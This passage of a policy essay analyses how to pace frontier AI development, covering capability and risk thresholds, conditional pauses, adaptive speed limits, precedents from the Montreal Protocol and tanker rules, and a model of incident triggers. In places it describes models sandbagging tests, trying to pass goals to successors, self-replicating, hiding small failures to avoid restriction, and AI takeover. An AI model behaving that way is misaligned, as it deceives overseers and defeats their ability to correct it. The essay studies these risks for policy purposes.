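- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
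- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating AI research and development, or dramatically accelerating it.

He chose capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and whose dangers would be hard to contain. He also looked for a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He deliberately set these thresholds high enough to exclude many real harms, because delaying a useful technology is also expensive. The last item on the list is the most relevant to pacing because it concerns the speed of AI progress.

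OpenAI's framework as it stood in 2024 shows how a company might match its response to the level of risk. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk areas. After adding its protections, it could deploy only models rated medium or below, and could keep developing a model rated high but not one rated critical.

### Pausing on a condition

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, supporters of a conditional pause proposed similar regulation. Evaluators might test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without help. If the model completed 80 percent of the component tasks with 80 percent reliability, its developer would have to stop improving capabilities until showing that the associated risk wouldn't arise.

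Supporters preferred this rule to an immediate pause because safety researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause began. They also expected that clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to pause for longer. They thought the rule would be easier to pass, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing and most people can agree that a company shouldn't build a very dangerous system. They conceded that a flat ban is simpler to explain and leaves less room for manipulation.

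A pause tied to a measured threshold could start too late. Supporters proposed adding a safety margin by setting the threshold low enough that a model would reach it well before becoming dangerous. For example, a pause could begin once a model passed ten tasks from an evaluator's list. Critics replied that laws and treaties take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start work on them long before any model reached the threshold.

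The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would apply the idea internationally. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed it in *Time* magazine in 2024. Its signatories, including at least the US and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the treaty in more detail. Training above a set amount of computing power would come under strict oversight, with audits of models, information security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

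Computing power is relatively easy to count, so it is a convenient way to choose which projects need an audit. But the amount needed for a given capability falls as methods improve, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous projects. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers a direct measure of model quality because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

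### Keeping safety level with capability

The fifth principle in Amodei's outline for legislation would put indicator triggers into American law. As Lifland quotes it, the principle would stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Unlike the waiting period, this block would last until safety and security had improved enough, which might take a week or several years.

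Anthropic already applies a narrower version to itself. Parekh reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improve. In the same essay, Amodei makes a much broader promise that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is a belief held by the company's own leaders, and outsiders cannot check whether it has been met.

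In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that several companies could base their limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard.

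The AI Futures Project would use measurements to adjust a restriction already in force. Lifland and colleagues suggest minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and safety work, which would leave about 5 percent for capability research. Nobody knows in advance how much this would slow progress. For their modelling, they assume that safety work would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research. They want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. If capabilities still grew too fast, the government could raise the minimums without having to work out exactly why.

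### A ceiling on risk

Capability is only a stand-in for danger. A highly capable model might be safe in a secure building, while a weaker one could do a lot of harm if criminals got hold of it. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues therefore described a risk ceiling as their best guess at the ideal system, although they thought it would take longer to prepare. Several independent assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe over a stated future period. A weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company was within the limit.

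Their figure of about 1 percent a month comes from an example in which, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 percent. They think that with risk assessments in force, the US could lower that chance to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

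Three frontier companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company has a chance *r* of causing a takeover in any month, the chance that no takeover happens is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. For that chance to be 60 percent, *r* must be about 0.94 percent, or roughly 1 percent per company per month. Lifland and colleagues would allow a risk above this average in some months, because the early stages are probably less dangerous than later ones.

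They admit this is "enormously high". The US aviation regulator requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A 1 percent chance spread evenly over a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit. The accident would also be far worse than a plane crash.

A monthly ceiling on risk also doesn't cap the total risk. Three companies, each at exactly 1 percent a month, would run a combined risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. If the rule slowed development and stretched the same period to 24 months, the total would rise to slightly more than half. The regulator would have to lower the monthly ceiling as the expected period grew, or limit the total as well.

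The risk ceiling has advantages over a fixed limit on computing power. Most of the delay from a fixed limit comes while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk ceiling should slow companies most in the later, more dangerous stages. It also encourages more precise remedies. For instance, a company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer methods, even if these used ten times as much computing power.

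### What tests can miss

Every indicator trigger depends on a measurement, and tests can understate what a model can do. A model that seems incapable might do much better with different prompts, further training or more tools, so the Carnegie Endowment primer recommends giving skilled researchers the time and resources to get the best performance they can. Tests can also overstate a model's capability when it has memorised answers to similar questions.

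Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is more troubling. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company might train its models to do badly on tests of AI research so it could progress faster without triggering tighter limits. They think auditors could probably detect this. Further training on research tasks should bring out a hidden ability, and AI auditors could review the company's work for signs of such sabotage. Some test questions would also be kept secret. These checks seem plausible against a company that cheats, but harder to trust against a model that understands the tests better than the people running them.

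Even when measured honestly, perplexity doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. In the figures that 凤凰网 gives from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure equivalent to perplexity, yet Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

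Kaplan thinks companies could also easily game the measure by changing how they train so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. And a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier for alignment. He would still track loss, along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all four, but somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

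Many thresholds are also vague. Google's framework referred to a model "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats, and OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance". Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold. Karnofsky proposes using a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. In the weapons example, a model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. If it succeeded, no practical test could provide further reassurance, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably assume there is a strong chance that the model has the dangerous capability.

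This makes the threshold clearer but puts it very close to the danger. Developers can compensate with a buffer, so that protections become due when a model seems near the tripwire. The size of the buffer should depend on how fast models are improving, which can change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's code. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose a regulator in 2025 had set a pause to start 0.05 points before the level it considered dangerous. That margin would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but less than four months at the new one.

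### When another company crosses the threshold

A pause at one company does not stop the others. If American companies reach the threshold within a few months of each other, a law can bind them all, but not their Chinese competitors. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the US leads China by about four to eight months in capability. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would need about a year to catch up. A conditional pause might therefore leave only about a year to find a solution.

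Monitoring during the pause helps with this problem. Evaluators can watch for rivals approaching the threshold, and the US could resume development if China were about to take the lead. Evaluators should also keep testing the paused company's existing models, since new tools may give them new abilities. But monitoring doesn't make the model safer. If the company hasn't solved the safety problem by the time a rival catches up, the government has to choose between accepting the danger and falling behind, a choice the Conditional AI Safety Treaty was designed to avoid.

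Theft could make the pause much shorter. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, asks readers to imagine a magic box that always correctly indicates whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Even with this box, slowing down only when it gave a warning would be a mistake. A company that comes close to building a dangerous model already has methods worth stealing, and a thief could use them without waiting for anyone's approval.

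### Who judges the risk

Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, whose August paper, published three months earlier, called a well-run risk ceiling ideal. The two positions are compatible, since the paper also warned that competent institutions would be hard to build, but the project now favours simpler limits. Lifland likewise prefers caps on computing power to Amodei's capability thresholds.

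Westover criticizes a system in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe and stop work if they reject its argument. But nobody knows how to make a compelling argument of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work might continue "with a stamp of approval". A hostile or corrupt government could also treat companies unequally and defend each decision as a matter of opinion. This would be harder under a limit on computing power that applied equally to everyone.

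Westover fears that halting a company's work after a bad test result would discourage companies from running tests in which models might misbehave, or from releasing models at all, leaving the public less aware of what AI can do. The usual reply is to have outside evaluators run the tests that companies would rather avoid. Amodei, Lifland and colleagues all want these evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees.

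Access doesn't settle disagreements about risk, though. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.2 percent and the company must slow down. If the most worried assessor gets a weight of 20 percent and the others get 40 percent each, the average is 0.84 percent and the company may carry on. The official who sets the weights can therefore determine the outcome, perhaps months before anyone sees the estimates.

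A larger margin would make such disputes matter less, because a company would have to stop while its models were still clearly short of the danger. Westover compares the alternative to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. But the less anyone trusts the measurements, the larger the margin has to be, and Westover thinks it now has to be so large that current models already fall inside it. Westover cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and embarrassing security failures at AI companies, and argues for restrictions now, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. One such restriction would be a six-month lag before companies may use new models for AI research.

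## The case for a schedule that evidence can revise

Westover's six-month lag would give researchers time to learn how to measure risk, and someone would then have to decide whether to change the lag based on what they learned. Under an adaptive schedule, a default timetable applies and officials revise its limits as evidence arrives. For example, developers might have to wait 90 days before using each of their new frontier models for capability research, and a review twice a year could shorten the wait to 60 days or lengthen it to 150.

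The difference between an adaptive schedule and a trigger matters most when the evidence is unclear. If auditors disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a trigger lets the company keep working while they argue, whereas an adaptive schedule makes it wait. Unlike a fixed calendar schedule, an adaptive one also lets officials correct a date that turns out to be wrong. But they still have to judge evidence, so all the problems of measuring capability and risk remain.

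### Learning by doing and by waiting

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make the most general argument for adaptive limits in *Technology Speed Limits*. They distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. People learn by doing when they develop or deploy more of it and see what happens. They learn by waiting when they hold its scale constant and watch for side effects, some of which take a while to appear. Waiting postpones the benefits, while doing is risky because a technology is hard to withdraw once it has spread. In the model, the level of the technology can never fall.

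This irreversibility makes restraint more valuable, because a regulator can allow more of the technology next year but can't take back what it allows this year.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a technology can be at level 0, 1 or 10 in each of two years, and there is an 80 percent chance that it is safe. Each level adds 1 unit of value to society a year if the technology is safe and subtracts 3 if it is dangerous, so each level is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 units a year on average. Going straight to level 10 is therefore worth an average of 2 units a year, or 4 over the two years.

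Now suppose that a year at level 1 would reveal whether the technology is safe. Starting there is worth 0.2 units in the first year. In the second year, society moves to level 10 if the technology is safe, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 units on average. If it is dangerous, society is stuck at level 1, which subtracts 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The total is 7.6, nearly twice the value of going straight to level 10. A timetable that moved to level 10 in the second year whatever the first year revealed would be worth only 2.2, less than going straight to level 10, because it would delay the benefits without using what society had learned.

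A company might choose differently. If it gains as much as society from a safe technology but bears only a third of the harm from a dangerous one, each level is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units a year to it. Going straight to level 10 is worth 12 units to the company, compared with 8.4 for the cautious plan, so it will choose to go straight there unless someone stops it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of the technology in each period. The company may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing as long as it complies. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. In the example, the cap is 1 in the first year, then 10 if the news is good and 1 if it is bad. In any one period, the technology can grow by at most the gap between the company's current level and the next cap.

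### The two theorems

The company probably knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and the regulator doesn't know how much more or exactly what the company wants. A rule that works well for one kind of company might fail badly for another, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by its worst case.

Let φ be a rule and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on the levels that the company chooses under it. V is the expected value of each level to society, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. F stands for what the company might learn and U for what it might want. The regulator then looks for the rule that solves

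max over φ of [ min over F and U of E( V(ℓ₁) + βV(ℓ₂) + β²V(ℓ₃) + … ) ].

Theorem 1 is that the adaptive speed limit, φ*, solves this problem. No tax, fixed cap or mixture of the two can guarantee society more.

The proof starts with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. With such a company, the regulator can do no better than control the technology directly, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that the speed limit never does worse than this guarantee. If the company goes up to the cap, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it has a reason, such as a worrying test result or the hope of learning more before it commits. Since the company takes harm less seriously than society does, anything that worries it enough to slow it down should worry society at least as much. Suppose the company in the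 example privately learns that the chance of danger is 80 percent. Each level is then worth −0.6 units a year to the company and −2.2 to society, so the company stops.

Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will want to keep the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule φ time-consistent if, after any history *h*, there is no other rule φ′ such that

E(V under φ′, given *h*) ≥ E(V under φ, given *h*) for every F and U,

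with a strictly greater value for at least one F and U. If there were such a φ′, the regulator would be tempted to switch to it, and the company might change its behaviour now to influence the switch. Theorem 2 is that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, φ* is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. A regulator can therefore keep the adaptive speed limit without binding itself in advance. This is attractive, since many pacing proposals depend on future officials carrying out promises that have become expensive.

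Both theorems rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good or bad and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. They also assume that the company's payoff is an increasing, convex function of society's payoff, which means roughly that the company feels gains more strongly than losses. This excludes a company that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, and a cap could not make such a company go faster. The model has only one company, with no rivals at home or abroad, and the regulator enforces the cap perfectly and wants only what is good for society.

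The guarantee also protects against the regulator's ignorance about the company, but not against its mistakes about the danger. If the regulator wrongly started by assuming a 1 percent chance of danger, it would set a very high cap, and that cap would still be optimal under the theorem. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a few weeks before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, they thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because companies had built more powerful systems without causing significant harm and people had learned a lot from them.

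Time can also be used to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their model can include this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, with the change no more likely at higher levels than at lower ones. Their results still hold, but the right cap then depends on how quickly safety research works.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

A regulator who doesn't know how quickly safety research works can't promise both a level of risk and a date. Economists have studied a similar problem since Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared two ways for a government to control something such as air pollution. It can order factories to cut pollution by a fixed amount, or tax pollution and let them decide how much to cut.

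A government that knew all the costs and benefits could find the quantity *q** at which one more unit of clean air costs what it is worth, B′(*q**) = C′(*q**). It could order that quantity or set a tax equal to that cost, and the factories would clean the same amount either way. The two methods differ only when the government is uncertain. If cleaning turns out to be unexpectedly expensive, factories under an order must still do all of it, while factories under a tax will clean less and pay more tax, because they stop when another unit would cost more than the tax.

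Ideally, the government would issue what Weitzman calls a "contingency message", with a different instruction for every way that costs and benefits might turn out. He thought this was infeasible. The message would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand, it would depend on facts that often only the producer knows, and it would be out of date by the time anyone finished it. Governments therefore give simple instructions and accept the results until they revise the instructions. The more often they can revise, the less the original choice matters. This is a good argument for an adaptive schedule, because a simple limit with regular revisions can provide some of the benefits of a contingency message.

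Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies similar reasoning to the AI Futures Project's proposals. Under a risk ceiling, the regulator fixes the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe might happen) and lets the delay vary, so companies wait longer if safety research goes badly. If the regulator instead fixes how computing power is divided among customers, safety research and capability research, new capabilities arrive on fixed dates whether or not the safety research succeeds, and the risk varies. Neither rule is a price, so the parallel with Weitzman is loose, but in both cases the regulator can fix one outcome only by letting another vary.

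Gan sets both rules so that they cause a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes. If it is less productive, the delays are very different:

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the risk ceiling | Delay under fixed computing shares |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half as high | 25 months | 12 months |
| A quarter as high | 52 months | 12 months |

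If safety research turned out half as productive as expected, the ceiling would cause serious trouble for a country that could tolerate losing only a year. Fixed shares would keep the country on schedule but expose it to more risk than it had planned. If safety research achieved nothing, fixed shares would make a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely than at full speed, because the company would spend more months operating each dangerous model.

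The ceiling isn't always the safer rule. Gan compares it with the fixed shares in ten versions of how safety research might work. The fixed shares lower the chance of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. The ceiling can raise the risk because most of its delay comes late, when each extra month is most dangerous. An official who could revise either rule could at least split the error between extra delay and extra risk.

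### Seventeen months of safety work

Gan borrows an example from the AI Futures Project in which a company working at full speed would take 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A regulator wants to keep the hazard below a ceiling and delay development by no more than 12 months, so the company has 30 months in total.

Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, and a catastrophe could be expected within about 11 days. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. Safety research therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which is 5.8 halvings. If a company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months.

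Seventeen months fits within 30, but it leaves only 13 for development that normally takes 18. In Gan's solution, the company stops developing its models for the first 12 months and puts everything into safety. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18-month path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest continues to go to safety, and the company finishes in month 30.

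This plan meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure assumes full productivity, so the real difference would be larger. Gan also proves that no plan can meet both limits if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would not be enough. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unknown whether any plan can meet both.

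Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of 13 percent of the value of five years' service and all the value of the first two years. It is hard to imagine a government imposing this, or a company surviving it without help.

Better evidence would make the plan's losses much smaller. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, the company could stop development for only 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1 percent, again with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the regulator has to choose a plan before learning anything, but the long and short plans are identical for the first 7.5 months, so a regulator who received this evidence in that time could switch to the short one. Measured progress in safety research may therefore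 be as good a reason to move a date as an incident or a capability score.

Flexibility might still be worth less than this suggests. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that a regulator loses little by committing to constant shares of computing power before it knows how safety research works, at least among the rules he tests. The exception is when safety research also advances capabilities, as the AI Futures Project expects.

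Waiting for evidence also risks pausing too late. In the main scenario, a pause does the most good if it begins at the very start. Starting one after about month 16, with the usual amount of safety research, raises the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later risk left to prevent. The best starting time moves to about month 9 only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless later.

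All these numbers depend on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The 12-month limit also comes from the AI Futures Project. The project guesses that risk assessments could lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan treats that case as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. He calls the results "judgments, not estimates" and notes that other forecasts of the risk are much lower, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If the starting risk is lower, the 57 and 69 percent limits stay the same as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. His more general conclusion, that a ceiling and a deadline can conflict, doesn't depend on any of these figures.

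### How governments brought forward the end of CFCs

Governments have used adaptive schedules before. The best-known is in the Montreal Protocol, a September 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The original text, which Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), contains both a timetable and a procedure for changing it.

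The 1987 Montreal Protocol required member countries to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter, members had to assess these limits with the help of expert panels. They could then tighten the limits by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. The new limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them, and normally took effect six months after members received notice.

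The drafters also made the timetable hard to weaken. The 50 percent cut would happen unless member countries responsible for two-thirds of CFC consumption voted to stop it. A vote to tighten the limits needed the support of countries responsible for only half of consumption.

Members revised the timetable twice in five years, each time on the basis of the required assessments:

| Version | Cuts in CFC consumption from the 1986 level | Complete phase-out |
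|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 percent from July 1993, 50 percent from July 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent from 1995, 85 percent from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 percent from 1994 | 1996 |

UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) set a further review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". That review led to the dates in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992). The Copenhagen text also moved the phase-out of halons, a group of related chemicals, from 2000 to 1994, and allowed exceptions for uses that members agreed were essential. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

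Both scientific evidence and politics led to the earlier dates. Early in 1992, ozone over northern Europe fell to 20 percent below normal, and India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that news of accelerating ozone loss spurred on the Copenhagen meeting. But according to *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*, the new dates matched plans that the US and Europe had already announced that year. The 75 percent cut was a compromise between European pressure for 85 percent and an American goal of 70. The assessments probably helped most by giving willing governments a regular occasion to act.

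### How oil spills moved a timetable

Accidents did more than assessments to change the timetable for single-hull oil tankers. In March 1989 the single-hull tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. According to the US ocean agency NOAA, the spill inspired the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A section of the Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Tank vessel construction standards*, requires tankers in American waters to have a double hull, so that the inner layer can hold the oil if something pierces the outer one. Existing ships had to comply when they reached a certain age. PolicyRisk's summary of the statute gives final dates of 1 January 2010 for ships with single hulls and 1 January 2015 for those with only a double bottom or double sides.

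The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its own rule in 1992. IMO's *Tanker safety* explains that tankers above a certain size needed double hulls if ordered after 6 July 1993. Under a programme that began in 1995, owners had to convert or retire existing ships at ages of up to 30 years. The pace was slow because, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, shipyards could not have converted every tanker at once without severely disrupting world trade.

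Then the Erika sank off France in December 1999, and the Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002. Governments tightened the timetable after each spill:

| Type of single-hull tanker | 1992 rule | Final date set in 2001, after the Erika | Final date set in 2003, after the Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with the least protection | At up to 30 years of age | 2007 | 2005 |
| Smaller, or large with better protection | At up to 30 years of age | 2015 | 2010 |

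The existing timetable made these changes easier. The IMO's secretary-general, Efthimios Mitropoulos, told MarineLink that before the Prestige sank, the treaty already contained the principle of phasing out single hulls. Members therefore only had to agree on earlier dates.

The changes were still slow. The post-Erika timetable took effect in September 2003, nearly four years after the spill, and the Prestige sank during that wait. The next revision took effect in April 2005, almost two and a half years after the Prestige sank. The European Union tightened its own limits in 2003 without waiting for the IMO, in a regulation that names the Prestige (European Union (2003)). Throughout both delays, the older timetable continued to remove old ships. A rule that started only after an accident would have required nothing in those years.

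The tanker timetable is better evidence that governments will keep and tighten a schedule than that the schedule prevented spills. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) concluded that the American double-hull rule could not explain the decline in oil spills after 1990, partly because single-hull tankers were phased out so gradually. In 2004, fourteen years after the Act, the single-hull tanker Athos I struck a submerged anchor in the Delaware River and caused a large spill.

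Governments may also have moved the hull retirement dates partly because they were easy to move. French and Maltese investigators attributed the Erika's failure largely to age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate inspections. Retiring ships earlier addresses age directly, but it addresses the other causes only by removing ships that might have suffered from them. The IMO also strengthened inspections. A regulator with a waiting period for AI models could make a similar mistake by adding 30 days to the wait after an incident caused by a badly isolated test.

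### Where the analogy with AI fails

Manufacturers were able to replace CFCs and single hulls. The Montreal Protocol required countries to cooperate on finding alternative chemicals, and members could allow essential uses to continue. Shipyards already knew how to build double hulls, so the main problem was capacity. A firm date let companies plan their investment in the replacements. But nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI model reliably safe, and a date can't ensure that researchers will find out in time.

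The harm also developed slowly enough for governments to respond. Assessments every four years were frequent enough for the ozone layer, but an AI company that builds a new generation of models every four months would build 12 in that time, and three in the year that the treaty gave expert panels to report. Governments can still pass a better rule after an oil spill ruins a coast, but they might not have that chance after losing control of an advanced AI system.

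CFCs and tankers were also easy to count. Countries reported the production and trade of CFCs by weight, and an inspector could check a ship's hull and delivery date. A regulator can count AI chips too, but Gan points out that it is harder to tell whether a company is using them for safety research or capability research. Companies might dispute whether they had broken the rule, and officials would have more trouble telling whether a revision had worked.

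Finally, each of these revisions tightened the limits on products that governments had already decided to eliminate. Governments made only narrow exceptions, such as allowing essential uses of CFCs and letting some tankers that passed inspection sail until as late as 2015. An AI schedule would also have to loosen when the evidence was favorable, because its purpose is to let development continue at a safer speed. Neither precedent shows that officials would be willing to loosen limits, or that the public would let them.

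## Whether the warning comes in time

An incident trigger does nothing until something has gone wrong, so it can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures happen first, someone notices and reports them, and the restriction takes effect before the catastrophe. Indicator triggers don't need an incident, but someone still has to take the measurement and act on it in time.

### How often the first warning would be the catastrophe

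Suppose, as a simple illustration, that the chance of an AI incident causing more than *s* dollars of damage is proportional to *s*⁻ᵃ. If *a* is 1, incidents ten times as costly are a tenth as common. If *a* is 0.5, they are about a third as common, so a larger share of incidents are enormous. Nobody has enough records of AI accidents to know the real curve.

Let *T* be the damage that fires the trigger and *C* the damage that counts as a catastrophe. The chance that the first incident above *T* also exceeds *C* is then

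P(damage > *C*) / P(damage > *T*) = (*T*/*C*)ᵃ.

With a trigger of $1 billion and a catastrophe level of $1 trillion, *T*/*C* is one thousandth. The first warning would also be the catastrophe 0.1 percent of the time if *a* is 1, and about 3 percent of the time if *a* is 0.5. As a rough comparison, Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that *a* is about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per data breach, which would make the chance 0.8 percent. AI accidents may follow a quite different curve.

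A long run of small incidents would be weak evidence about which curve is right. Even if *a* is 0.5, there is a 72 percent chance that ten incidents above the trigger all stay below the catastrophe level.

Lowering the trigger reduces the chance of having no warning, but the trigger then fires more often:

| Trigger | Chance that the first warning is the catastrophe (*a* = 1) | Same chance (*a* = 0.5) | Firings compared with a $1 billion trigger (*a* = 1) | Same comparison (*a* = 0.5) |
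|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| $100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10 times | 3 times |
| $10 million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 100 times | 10 times |

Nearly all the extra firings would be false alarms, with no catastrophe about to follow. Suppose a $1 billion incident happens once every five years and *a* is 1. A $10 million trigger would then fire 20 times a year, and if each firing suspended training for 90 days, training would hardly ever resume. A low trigger is therefore practical only if it starts something mild, such as an investigation or a few extra days of waiting, and harsher measures are reserved for larger incidents.

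### What a slow response adds

In the model so far, AI is equally dangerous every month. Suppose instead that its damage potential doubles every three months, so that the same kind of failure does twice as much harm as it would have three months earlier. Over a 12-month response lag, damage potential doubles four times, to 16 times its starting level. Incidents above the catastrophe level then happen 16ᵃ times as often as at the start, which is 16 times if *a* is 1 and 4 times if *a* is 0.5. The multiplier is smaller when *a* is 0.5 because enormous incidents were already fairly common.

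The total risk during the lag depends on how often incidents happen. If *r* is the yearly number of incidents above the trigger at the start, and the lag lasts *L* years, the expected number of catastrophes before the restriction takes effect is

*r* × (*T*/*C*)ᵃ × (2⁴ᵃᴸ − 1) / (4*a* ln 2).

With one such incident a year and the $1 billion trigger, a 12-month lag carries a risk of about 0.5 percent if *a* is 1 and 7 percent if *a* is 0.5. With the 57-day lag from the earlier example, the risks are about 0.02 and 0.6 percent. The 12-month lag is a little over six times as long, but its risk is about 28 times as high if *a* is 1 and 12 times as high if *a* is 0.5.

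Growth doesn't change the first calculation, however. As damage potential rises, incidents above *T* and above *C* become more common in the same proportion, so the share of warnings that are catastrophes stays the same. Fast progress is therefore a reason to keep the trigger low and the lag short, but not by itself a reason to give up on incident triggers.

The model leaves out two factors that improve the outlook. Companies fix faults after an incident, which should make a repeat less likely, and a regulator can learn from near misses that cause almost no harm, such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

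The model fails altogether if dangers don't come in a smooth range of sizes. An AI system that can almost guide an amateur through making a biological weapon causes no epidemic, not even a small one, but a slightly better system might cause a disaster. The model also fails if AI systems hide their failures until they are capable of large ones. A system that understood that people would restrict it after a small failure might avoid or hide small failures to prevent this.

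### Failures that nobody sees

Concealment doesn't have to be complete to matter. Let *p* be the chance from the first formula, and let *h* be the share of non-catastrophic incidents above the trigger that never reach the regulator. If everyone notices a catastrophe, the chance that the first incident the regulator hears about is a catastrophe is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)].

| Share of smaller incidents that stay hidden | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
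|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 3% |
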